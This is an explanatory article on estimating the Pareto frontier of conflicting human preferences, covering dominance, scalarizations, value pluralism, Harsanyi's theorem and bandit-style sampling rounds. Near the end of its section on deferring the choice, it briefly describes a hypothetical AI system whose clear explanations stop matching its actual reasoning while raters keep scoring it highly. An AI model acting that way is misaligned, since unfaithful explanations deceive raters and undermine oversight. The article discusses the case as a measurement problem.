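# Learning the Pareto frontier of conflicting human preferences round by round

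## Preference objectives, trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

Multi-objective optimization is the branch of mathematics that studies how to choose when several objectives matter and no single option is best for all of them. It came out of operations research and is now used by engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers. Its central object, the Pareto frontier (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), is roughly the set of trade-offs that remain after removing every option that another option clearly beats. In many applications nobody knows the frontier beforehand, so a learner has to estimate it from people's noisy judgements, one round of feedback at a time. This section assumes every score is known exactly, because the definitions are easier to understand without noise.

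An *option* is anything one can choose and score, such as an action, a chatbot's reply, or a policy, which is a rule for acting. Researchers who study bandits, which are problems of learning by trial among a list of choices, call an option an arm. A *preference objective* is one respect in which people judge options better or worse. With two objectives, each option has two scores, and one can plot it as a point. Higher scores are better throughout.

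### Where the conflict comes from

One person's preferences can conflict with each other. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) gives the example of a trip across town. The car may be quicker and more comfortable than the subway, but it costs more and is less reliable in a city that jams easily. A traveller who wants speed, comfort, low cost and reliability therefore cannot have all four.

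Different people's preferences can conflict even when each person is clear about what they want. Hayes and colleagues also describe a lake with a dam at its outlet. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water over winter and spring for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the level to stay within a range that avoids floods.

An evaluator can also set the criteria. In their survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) treat helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives in training a language model. Setting such criteria creates a trade-off wherever two of them conflict, even if a particular user doesn't feel torn between them.

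The mathematics is the same for all of these, since each option has a list of scores. They differ in who can settle the trade-off. The traveller can settle hers alone. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a committee or legislature whose members have different agendas. Such a group first has to decide how much each member's view counts.

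*Weights* are separate from the scores. They are non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to one and express how much each objective counts. Many papers call the list of weights a preference vector, which is a little confusing because the objectives are preferences too. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to different sites. The objectives are the expected kilos of each mineral, and the weights are the market prices, rescaled to sum to one. The weights change daily with the prices, even though the ore at each site stays the same.

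Disagreements are hard to diagnose when scores and weights are blended into one number. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that smashes a vase instead of swerving, which would have meant a 0.5% higher chance of bumping into the family dog. The owner might dispute the score, objecting that the robot overestimated the danger to the dog. Or she might accept the figure but dispute the weights, because she thinks such a small risk of a harmless bump was worth taking to save the vase. If the robot had used only a blended number, she could not tell which complaint to make.

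### Dominance

Suppose a language model can give five replies to the same request, and raters score each reply from 0 to 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The scores are invented.

| Option | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | none |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | none |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | none |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | none |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | B and C |

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B and C both dominate E, so nobody who cares only about these two objectives has a reason to choose E, whatever weights they give them. Neither A nor D dominates the other, because A is far more helpful and D is far more harmless. Dominance therefore ranks only some pairs, while a single score ranks them all.

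An option is *Pareto optimal* if no other option dominates it. The *Pareto set* is the set of such options, here A, B, C and D. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of their score vectors, the four points on the page. Some papers use these terms more loosely. For example, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies both names to the set of policies.

Pareto optimality also has a weaker form. An option *strictly dominates* another if it is better on every objective, and an option is *weakly Pareto optimal* if nothing strictly dominates it. Add a sixth reply F, with scores (0.9, 0.1). A dominates F, because the two tie on helpfulness and A is more harmless. But no reply beats F on both objectives, so F is weakly Pareto optimal without being Pareto optimal. *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (2026) gives a more extreme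 example, (1, 1) and (1, 0), where the second option scores 0 on one objective and is still weakly optimal. An option that is best on any one objective is always weakly optimal, however badly it does on the rest. Every Pareto optimal option is also weakly optimal. The options that are only weakly optimal are those like F, which tie with a better option on at least one objective and lose to it on another. Some methods for finding the frontier guarantee only weak Pareto optimality.

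### What a weighted sum can reach

A *scalarization* turns several scores into one number, so that ordinary optimization can take over. The simplest is the weighted sum, or linear scalarization. Write w for the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w for the weight on harmlessness. The five replies then have these totals:

- A: 0.2 + 0.7w
- B: 0.5 + 0.2w
- C: 0.6 − 0.1w
- D: 0.9 − 0.6w
- E: 0.4

D has the highest total when w is below 0.5, B when w is between 0.5 and 0.6, and A when w is above 0.6. C never has the highest total, because it beats B only when w is below 1/3 and beats D only when w is above 0.6.

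The picture shows why. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an option. At helpfulness 0.5, the segment from B to D is at harmlessness 0.7, while C is at only 0.6. Whatever its slope, the line therefore passes C before it reaches at least one of B and D, so no choice of weights selects C.

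C can still be a good compromise, as a second version of the mining example from Roijers and colleagues illustrates. In this version there are two minerals and three sites. The first two sites each have only one mineral. The third has both, but so little in total that no set of prices makes it the most valuable. The owner may still prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. This preference is rational, but it doesn't rank sites by a weighted sum, so a search that considers only weighted sums will never find the site the owner wants.

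### Tossing a coin between B and D

So far the model has had to pick one reply. If it instead tosses a fair coin, giving B on heads and D on tails, its average score is (0.5, 0.7). This dominates C, with equal helpfulness and more harmlessness. If the coin lands on B 60% of the time, the average is (0.54, 0.66), which beats C on both objectives. C is therefore not even weakly Pareto optimal if random mixtures count as options.

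The Pareto frontier therefore depends on what we decide to count as an option. Without mixtures, it consists of four separate points. With mixtures, it is a bent line from A to B to D, and C is no longer on it. Each point on the line can be achieved by choosing between options with a suitably weighted coin. Comparing the original options two at a time will not reveal that a mixture dominates C. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) criticizes earlier work on bandits on these grounds, using an example in which five actions all look undominated when compared in pairs, but mixtures of the others dominate two of them.

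A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Allowing mixtures makes the set of attainable average scores convex, because mixtures fill in exactly those segments. At any point on the outer edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line (a flat plane, with three objectives) that touches the set there and has all of it on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights, so every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. Where the outer edge has dents, points inside them may have no such line, and weighted sums can miss them. Frontiers are called convex or non-convex accordingly. In papers that minimise losses instead of maximising scores, the diagrams are upside down by comparison.

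Qiu and colleagues prove an exact version for reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards. In their setting, which has finitely many states and actions, the scores attainable by policies that can randomise form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. The Pareto set consists of exactly the policies that maximise a weighted sum of the scores for some set of weights that are all above zero. If some weights can be zero, the maximisers are exactly the weakly optimal set. F, for example, enters this larger set because it ties with A when all the weight is on helpfulness. If policies cannot randomise, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is still Pareto optimal, but some Pareto optimal policies may not maximise any such sum.

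When options vary continuously, as a model's settings do, the shape of the objectives can provide convexity without randomising. In *Optimization on Pareto sets*, Roy, So and Ma (2023) assume that each objective is a strongly convex loss, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Every Pareto optimal setting then minimises some weighted sum of the losses. The losses of a deep network seldom meet this assumption.

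Even on a convex frontier, several points can tie for the best weighted total. With equal weights (w = 0.5), B and D both total 0.6, as does every mixture of the two. An optimizer that returns one answer may therefore return any point on that edge of the frontier. Every point on the frontier is optimal for some choice of weights, but the user can't use the weights to choose among points on a flat edge. Qiu and colleagues consider this a serious defect.

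### The Tchebycheff scalarization

A different scalarization, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev (the spelling varies), avoids both problems. Take an *ideal point* made up of the best score available on each objective, here (0.9, 0.9), which no single reply attains. For each option, work out how far it falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiply each shortfall by its weight, and keep only the largest result. Then choose the option for which that largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In symbols, with scores sᵢ, ideal values zᵢ and weights λᵢ, one minimises

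maxᵢ λᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ).

With weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, the replies compare as follows.

| Option | 0.4 × helpfulness shortfall | 0.6 × harmlessness shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.18 | **0.18** |
| D | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

C wins, and it goes on winning for any helpfulness weight between 1/3 and 1/2.

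This result is not a coincidence. C falls short by 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness. Weights inversely proportional to these shortfalls are 3/7 and 4/7, which make the two weighted shortfalls equal, at about 0.17. To do better, another option would have to fall short by less than C on both objectives, and none does. This reasoning does not depend on the frontier's shape, so it holds even where the frontier has dents. It does require every shortfall to be above zero, and A's shortfall on helpfulness is exactly zero. Careful definitions avoid this problem by putting the ideal point slightly beyond the best scores.

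*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates the general theorem, from 1983, that an option is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if some weights make it a Tchebycheff winner. If it is the only winner for those weights, it is Pareto optimal outright. F still qualifies as weakly optimal, even though A dominates it, because the two can tie when nearly all the weight is on helpfulness. Roijers and colleagues use a version that adds a very small multiple of the summed shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the dominating option.

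The weights act as exchange rates in a weighted sum, like the mineral prices, but in the Tchebycheff form they set the balance between shortfalls. Where the frontier is continuous, the best point usually has equal weighted shortfalls. If the example allows mixtures and the weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6, the best point is a 60/40 mixture of B and D, with shortfalls of 0.36 and 0.24. Different weights select different points along the edge between B and D, so the user regains the control she lacked with the weighted sum.

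There is a price in computation. Taking a maximum puts kinks in the function, and methods that follow slopes handle kinks badly. To get within ε of the best value they need on the order of 1/ε² steps, against 1/ε for a smooth function, even when the objectives themselves are convex. Lin and colleagues round off the kinks by replacing the maximum with

μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ(zᵢ − sᵢ)/μ),

which approaches the true maximum as the smoothing parameter μ shrinks.

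Tchebycheff scalarization is worth the extra trouble only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses it to improve agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it carry out tasks. On one of its benchmarks, the search had two undominated harnesses in its early generations, but by the last generation one harness was best on both objectives. The frontier was then a single point, with no non-convex regions that a weighted sum could miss.

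Whether a mixture is acceptable depends on the people who receive its outcomes. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicines at random. They also distinguish between caring about the average over many uses and caring about each individual outcome. In the example, a fair coin flip between B and D has an average score of (0.5, 0.7), and the largest weighted shortfall of that average is 0.16, which is better than C's 0.18. But each user receives either B or D, and both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.24. For a user who asks once and judges the reply by that measure, C is therefore the best reply, even if mixtures are allowed.

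## Why keep the whole frontier instead of choosing one compromise

A mine owner who knows the mineral prices needs only one site, the one whose ore is worth the most. She has no use for the rest of the frontier. The case for finding all of it concerns people who are worse informed than she is, and it runs as follows:

1. People have several objectives, and these conflict.
2. When learning begins, nobody knows the right weights, and there may be no right weights.
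3. Whatever the weights turn out to be, discarding dominated options does no harm.
4. The learner should therefore find the undominated options and leave the choice among them to a later step, for which some person or body can answer.

### Several objectives in conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that basic values such as liberty, equality, mercy and honesty have no common measure, and that some conflicts between them cannot be settled without losing something important. His view is a form of *value pluralism*, the position that there are many different moral values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes a foundational version, in which nothing more basic underlies these values, from a weaker one. In the weaker version, values such as knowledge and beauty matter because they contribute to a single underlying value, such as pleasure.

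The case for the frontier depends only on the weaker version. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only basic value, still has to trade knowledge against beauty when she can't have both. Unlike Berlin, she believes there is an exchange rate between them, set by how much pleasure each brings, though she may not know what it is.

Pluralists often appeal to regret. Someone can choose correctly and still reasonably regret what she gave up, which would be odd if she had only taken more of the same thing. Thomas Hurka replied that giving one person ten units of pleasure instead of giving another person five also leaves something to regret, even though only one value is involved. Regret therefore doesn't settle whether an exchange rate exists, but pluralists and their opponents both accept that the choice involves a loss.

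People's ratings of AI output also show conflicting preferences. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. In 85.3% of cases, the people who rated the same reply did not all give the same rating. That figure overstates the conflict, since a 4 and a 5 on the five-point scale count as disagreement, and three people answering at random would differ 96% of the time. The differences between groups are better evidence, because pure noise would not correlate with sex or ethnicity. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants.

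Raters also called 20.8% of the emotionally aware replies toxic, so a reply can do well on one objective and badly on another. But the two objectives conflict only if the model has no available reply that does as well on both.

### Weights nobody knows, and weights that may not exist

Suppose the mine owner has to buy equipment today for next year. She doesn't know next year's prices, but there will be prices, and she can look for evidence about them. Berlin, by contrast, thought there was no correct rate to discover for trading liberty against equality. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026), an essay on why fixed statements of human values are not enough to make AI systems safe, applies this to machine learning and argues that finding better weights would not solve the problem because no correct weights exist.

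Standard utility theory rules this out by assumption. Its *completeness* axiom requires a person either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without it. He thought completeness was perhaps the most doubtful of the axioms, since real people violate it and it isn't clear that a rational person must obey it. In a correction to the paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, but true when a finite number of linear functions define the preference order. Dominance on average scores is such an order, with one linear function for each objective.

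Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that if a person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, a set of utility functions represents them instead of a single one. She ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does.

Suppose a user comparing the five replies from the earlier example is sure only that helpfulness deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.55. B has a higher total than A, C and E at every weight in that range. D has a higher total than B below 0.5 and a lower one above it, so she can't rank those two. She has narrowed the four undominated replies to two without choosing an exact weight. If she allowed every weight from 0 to 1, all four would remain.

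A person who can't rank two options might just think they are equally good. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, describe a test for this, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. Their example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two careers are not equal.

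The test also works on replies. A and D have the same weighted total only when the weight on helpfulness is 7/13, about 0.54. At that weight, raising A's helpfulness from 0.90 to 0.91 gives A the higher total. If a user still has no preference after that improvement, their original lack of preference did not mean they considered the two replies equally good.

Philosophers disagree about what she was reporting. She may have weights without knowing them. John Broome and others think "better" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Raz thought that some options can't be compared. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two options can also be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

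Chang argues for parity by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang thinks a small difference on one dimension cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Since neither artist is more creative and they aren't equally creative, they must be on a par. Several philosophers have objected to this step-by-step reasoning, which resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to matter.

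Philosophers often call options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. Researchers who collect human feedback tend to call the same judgement incomparability. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) warns that the word "incommensurable" covers several loosely related ideas.

If the user has weights she hasn't worked out, more questions will narrow them down, and one can later judge the learner's choices by those weights. If the options are on a par or incomparable, more questions won't help, and a learner that requires an answer will record weights she doesn't have. The small-improvement test can't distinguish these cases, because someone unsure of her weights would also fail to rank the improved A against D. So a designer has no ready way to know at the start of learning which case applies.

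### Harsanyi's case for a single weighted sum

The strongest argument for choosing one compromise comes from economics. By the 1950s many economists had stopped trying to add up people's happiness, and Abram Bergson had proposed that each person choose whatever function of social conditions fitted their own values. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a rational person has far less freedom in choosing this function than Bergson's proposal allowed.

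His aggregation theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives it three premises:

- The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the same axioms.
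- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that some choice of positive weights aᵢ makes the overall ranking agree with the weighted sum

Σᵢ aᵢ E[uᵢ],

where E[uᵢ] is person i's expected utility.

In outline, the argument starts with each lottery's list of expected utilities, one per person. By the third premise, two lotteries with the same list are equally good overall, so the overall value depends only on the list. Expected utility theory makes that value linear in probabilities, so the value of a fifty-fifty mixture of two lotteries is exactly halfway between their values. A function of the list that behaves this way is a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights can all be positive because helping one person and harming nobody counts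 as an improvement.

If the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are treated as the utilities of two people, the premises rule out ranking reply C above both B and D. A fair coin toss between B and D dominates C on average scores, so the toss is better overall by the third premise. An expected-utility ranking never places a lottery above all of its possible outcomes, so B or D must be better than C. The earlier user, who gets one reply and judges it by its largest shortfall, ranks C above both and so has to give up one of the premises.

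If all the premises hold, a single weighted sum is enough, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Greaves explains that a person's preferences fix her utility function only up to a choice of scale and zero point, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling one person's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged but gives them more weight in the sum. For the replies, equal weights produce a tie between B and D, but if we double the helpfulness scores, A wins.

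*Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* also notes that the theorem lets some people count for more than others. Harsanyi thought he could justify equal weights by arguing that a rational observer with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average utility. This argument still requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale. It also has no obvious counterpart for helpfulness and harmlessness, which are not people the observer could be.

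The other weak point is completeness, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) dropped it for both individuals and society and obtained a set of aggregation rules, each utilitarian in a generalised sense, instead of a single sum. For someone who accepts the other premises, this result is nearly an argument for keeping a frontier.

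Those other premises are also open to doubt. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that expected utility theory cannot account for the fairness of a lottery. If there is one treatment and two equally deserving patients, giving it to either is equally good, so the theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first patient. But many people think the coin toss is fairer.

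Where its premises hold, Harsanyi's theorem still lets a learner keep only the options that score highest under some set of weights, so it can drop C and keep A, B and D. Choosing among those three requires the weights, and a person who already has reliable weights has little reason to learn the whole frontier.

### When a dominated option deserves to stay

The third step of the argument is that if B is better than E on every objective, B has a higher weighted sum for any weights. This inference is valid, but it depends on the list of objectives being the right one. If the chatbot's designers forgot accuracy and raters now scored the same five replies on it, B might no longer be better than E on every objective.

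| Option | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Accuracy | Dominated before | Dominated now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | no | no |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | no | no |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | no | no |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | no | no |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | yes | no |

E is now undominated. With a weight of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.2 on each of the others, it is the best reply, scoring 0.70 to D's 0.66. A learner that discarded E in an early round and kept no record of it can no longer offer the reply that a user who cares about accuracy would want.

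When leaving out an objective changes the frontier, the error is almost always to exclude options that belong there. Adding an objective can make a dominated option undominated, but it can make an undominated option dominated only if another option ties with it on every earlier objective. However, adding every conceivable objective makes the frontier so large that it excludes very few options. If 1,000 options have independent random scores, on average about 7 are undominated on two objectives and about 29 on three.

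Averaging can also hide a model's errors on individual groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two equally large groups, one choosing a given answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, yet its average matches the population's 50%. If the only objective is to match the population, no other model can dominate this one. A separate objective for each group would expose the error.

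Some preferences should not count as objectives. Raters may like flattery, or prefer a reply because of a false belief. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the last word on their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs deserve no such deference. A bad objective mostly keeps replies on the frontier that should be discarded. For example, D dominates a flattering reply that scores (0.3, 0.8), but if flattery is added as an objective, that reply stays on the frontier. A bad objective can also remove a good reply when satisfying the preference is itself bad. If two replies tie on everything else and one contains a demeaning joke that raters enjoyed, the learner will discard the one without the joke.

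Dominance can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 for one group of users and 0.5 for another, while a second policy scores 0.5 for both. The first dominates the second, but someone who values equality for its own sake may still see something good in the second. Greaves counts this belief as a principled reason to reject the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Few people would choose the equal policy here, since it makes nobody better off, but they might if the gap itself caused resentment or a loss of trust. Designers can include such concerns by scoring the gap as a separate objective.

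Chang doubts the principle even when the list is complete. She suggests that adding pleasure to a life while leaving everything else the same may make the life worse overall, because the pleasure is then out of proportion. A joke can spoil a letter of condolence in the same way. Designers can again add an objective, such as appropriateness, but by then they are making most of the value judgements before any learning starts.

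Parity also affects the definition of dominance. Some writers require the winning option to be "not worse" on the other objectives, instead of "at least as good". The two phrases mean the same thing when everything is comparable. In *Parity and Pareto*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that with parity the "not worse" definition leads to cycles. Suppose two readers each consider poems and stories to be on a par, even when one of the two is slightly improved, and an editor has four ways to assign them.

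| Assignment | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | improved poem | story |
| 2 | poem | improved poem |
| 3 | improved story | poem |
| 4 | story | improved story |

Under the looser rule, assignment 1 dominates 2, because the first reader gets a better poem and the second gets one that is not worse. By the same reasoning, 2 dominates 3, 3 dominates 4, and 4 dominates 1. Every assignment is dominated by another, so no undominated option remains. Under the stricter rule, none dominates any other, so all four stay.

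### Leaving the choice to a later step

Spizzirri grants that a frontier improves on a single score, but thinks it only postpones the problem, because a system that acts still has to pick one point. Spizzirri sees three ways to pick it. The system can apply weights implicitly, which brings back the common measure that pluralists deny. It can break the tie arbitrarily, but then the result no longer reflects anyone's values. Or it can ask a person every time, but that doesn't scale, and a record of what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to choose.

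An operator who picks a point on the frontier hasn't necessarily used implicit weights. If the operator picks B, an observer can find weights that give B the highest total, but the operator may not have used those weights or any common measure. Bernard Williams called it a baseless assumption that people can weigh two considerations rationally only by reducing them to a third. Many pluralists appeal instead to practical wisdom, the trained judgement of a sensible person, although they have had trouble explaining how it works. If the operator picks C and each user gets one reply, no weighted sum can reproduce the choice.

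An arbitrary choice isn't always a bad one, either. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. By the second standard, either of two incommensurable options is a justified choice. Chang disagrees when the options are truly incomparable, because she thinks a justified choice requires some positive relation between them, and being on a par is enough. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, defends choices between incomparable options on grounds meant to be acceptable to people who share Chang's general view.

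Repeated arbitrary choices are riskier. Suppose a user who can't rank A against D swaps A for D, and later swaps D for a slightly worse version of A. Each swap is defensible on its own, but she ends up with an option that A dominates. Broome argues that choosing D over A also means rejecting everything worse than A, unless she disowns the earlier choice. To apply this rule and catch the second swap, a learner needs a record of A, which it has if it keeps the undominated options from earlier rounds but not if it keeps only its current compromise.

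Asking people to choose policies is less of a burden than asking them to choose individual replies. A committee can pick one policy from the frontier, publish its reasons and revisit the decision later. Users can also choose for themselves. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a request can name several values and how strongly the reply should express each. Across ten models, they found that the control was uneven, so users may not get the trade-off they choose.

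The best defence of postponing the choice is that other people can then see it and object. A critic of B who can see the frontier can point to D and say that the operator gave up 0.4 of harmlessness to gain 0.4 of helpfulness. If the system had learned only B, she would not know D was available. Spizzirri's own criticism of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers to fit written principles, supports this defence. The principles require the model to be both helpful and harmless, so it develops weights for the two during training. Even its designers can't read these weights, and Spizzirri thinks that hiding them makes matters worse.

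Settling disagreements early can also change what a system learns. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreements between raters. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote before training. The study didn't test keeping a frontier, because each run produced a single model and the comparison covered only toxicity.

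Much of Spizzirri's argument still holds under this defence. Someone still has to choose, perhaps with no correct answer, and a frontier doesn't determine who should choose. If the people who choose later are careless or unaccountable, postponing the choice gains little.

It also assumes that the objectives keep their meaning. Spizzirri gives the example of a system trained to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. It later becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't match its actual reasoning. Raters who score clarity will still give it high marks, even though clarity and faithfulness are now separate objectives. Repeatedly collecting ratings on the old list won't reveal this, so someone has to notice that the list is out of date and change it.

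## Why the frontier is estimated and updated each round

So far, the five replies have had known scores. In practice, a reply's helpfulness score is the average rating that a population of raters would give it, and the learner has ratings from only some of them. Sample averages contain errors, and a reply's place on the frontier depends on how its averages compare with those of every other reply. The learner therefore estimates the frontier and updates the estimate as more ratings come in. Most of the theory assumes that the true frontier is fixed and only the learner's knowledge of it changes.

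### How small errors change the frontier

Suppose 25 people rate each reply on both objectives, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, as yes-or-no answers do when opinion splits evenly. An average of 25 ratings has a standard error (its typical error) of 0.5/√25 = 0.1. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.14, because both averages contain error. B's true harmlessness exceeds E's by 0.1, less than this standard error, so E gets the higher harmlessness average about 24% of the time.

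This mistake alone doesn't put E on the estimated frontier, because C also dominates E. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, E looks undominated about 9% of the time. Admitting a dominated option is a *false inclusion*. The bigger risk here is a *false omission*, which means leaving out an undominated option. C is better than B only on harmlessness, by 0.1, and B appears to dominate C about 22% of the time.

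One bad average can affect several replies at once. If we add replies G at (0.65, 0.45) and H at (0.60, 0.48), only B dominates them. If B's harmlessness average comes out at 0.44 instead of 0.50, a smaller error than is typical, and the other averages are right, G and H both join the estimated frontier.

Crepon, Garivier and Koolen (2024) prove in *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* that the Pareto set can change in only two ways. Either one member comes to dominate another, or an option outside the set is no longer dominated by any member. A learner that has ruled out both changes for its current estimate has the right set.

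*Learning the Pareto Front Using Bootstrapped Observation Samples* (Kim, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2023) calculates how large an error each option can tolerate. A dominated option's margin is the smallest amount that, added to all its scores, would leave no option dominating it. E's margin is 0.1, because adding that much brings it to (0.5, 0.5), and just above that point it would be more harmless than B and more helpful than C. C's margin is also 0.1, because B would dominate C if C's harmlessness were 0.1 lower. A's margin is 0.2.

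Some margins are zero, as with reply F at (0.9, 0.1), which tied with A on helpfulness and lost to it on harmlessness. The slightest overestimate of F's helpfulness puts it on the frontier, so no finite number of ratings can settle whether it belongs there. Theorists usually exclude such cases. For example, *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes *local stability*, meaning that the Pareto set stays the same under any small enough change to the scores. Near-ties satisfy this assumption but take a great many ratings to resolve.

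Noise also makes the estimated frontier look better than the true one. If 100 replies all have a true score of 0.5 and each gets 25 ratings, the highest average is typically about 0.75. Replies near the estimated frontier are partly there by luck, which is one reason to collect fresh ratings of them.

### The round protocol

Most procedures for learning the frontier repeat the same cycle:

1. Choose an option to try or a question to ask.
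2. Observe the feedback.
3. Update the averages and their confidence intervals.
4. Classify each option as surely dominated, surely undominated or undecided.
5. If any option is undecided, start another round and sample where the feedback will help to settle it. Otherwise stop and return the undominated options.

In the bandit literature, such a procedure consists of a sampling rule, a stopping rule and an answer rule. The feedback in step 2 may cover every objective or only one. Xue and colleagues show that with M objectives, getting feedback on one at a time can require up to M times as many samples as getting feedback on all of them at once, at least when the answer must be almost certain to be correct.

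A *confidence interval* is a range around an average, calculated so that it contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The learner classifies options by comparing the upper and lower limits of these intervals. In *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits*, Shi (2026) discards an option when another option's lower limits dominate its upper limits. An option is surely undominated if, against each rival, its lower limit is above the rival's upper limit on at least one objective. Options that meet neither condition are undecided.

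With 25 ratings per reply, an ordinary 95% interval extends about 0.2 on either side of the average, and all five replies are undecided. With 150 ratings per reply, it extends 0.08 on either side. If the averages equal the true scores, the classification is as follows.

| Option | Helpfulness interval | Harmlessness interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.12 to 0.28 | surely undominated |
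| B | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.58 | surely undominated |
| C | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.52 to 0.68 | undecided |
| D | 0.22 to 0.38 | 0.82 to 0.98 | surely undominated |
| E | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.48 | undecided |

C is undecided because B may be just as harmless. E is undecided because it may be more harmless than B and more helpful than C.

The learner should keep sampling B as well as the undecided replies, C and E. B's own place is secure, but the status of C and E also depends on its harmlessness. The learner should also keep sampling D, which may turn out to dominate E. It can stop sampling A, which is clearly less harmless than C and E. *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification* (Kaufmann and Richert, 2023) describes a 2016 algorithm that works this way, sampling an accepted option until it cannot dominate any remaining candidate. At about 385 ratings each, the intervals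 are narrow enough to settle C and E.

A learner that has to stop early can still return a useful answer. One algorithm in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* always samples the least-tried option among those it has not yet eliminated. As long as every confidence interval contains its true value, the remaining options include the whole Pareto set in every round. Stopping early may therefore leave extra options in the answer, but it won't exclude any that are Pareto-optimal.

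The condition about the intervals is demanding. Five replies and two objectives give ten intervals, and the learner checks them all after every round. If each has a 5% chance of missing the true value at each check, some will almost certainly miss sooner or later. Procedures with proofs therefore use wider intervals. Shi uses a half-width of

√(2 log(2Kdt²/δ) / N),

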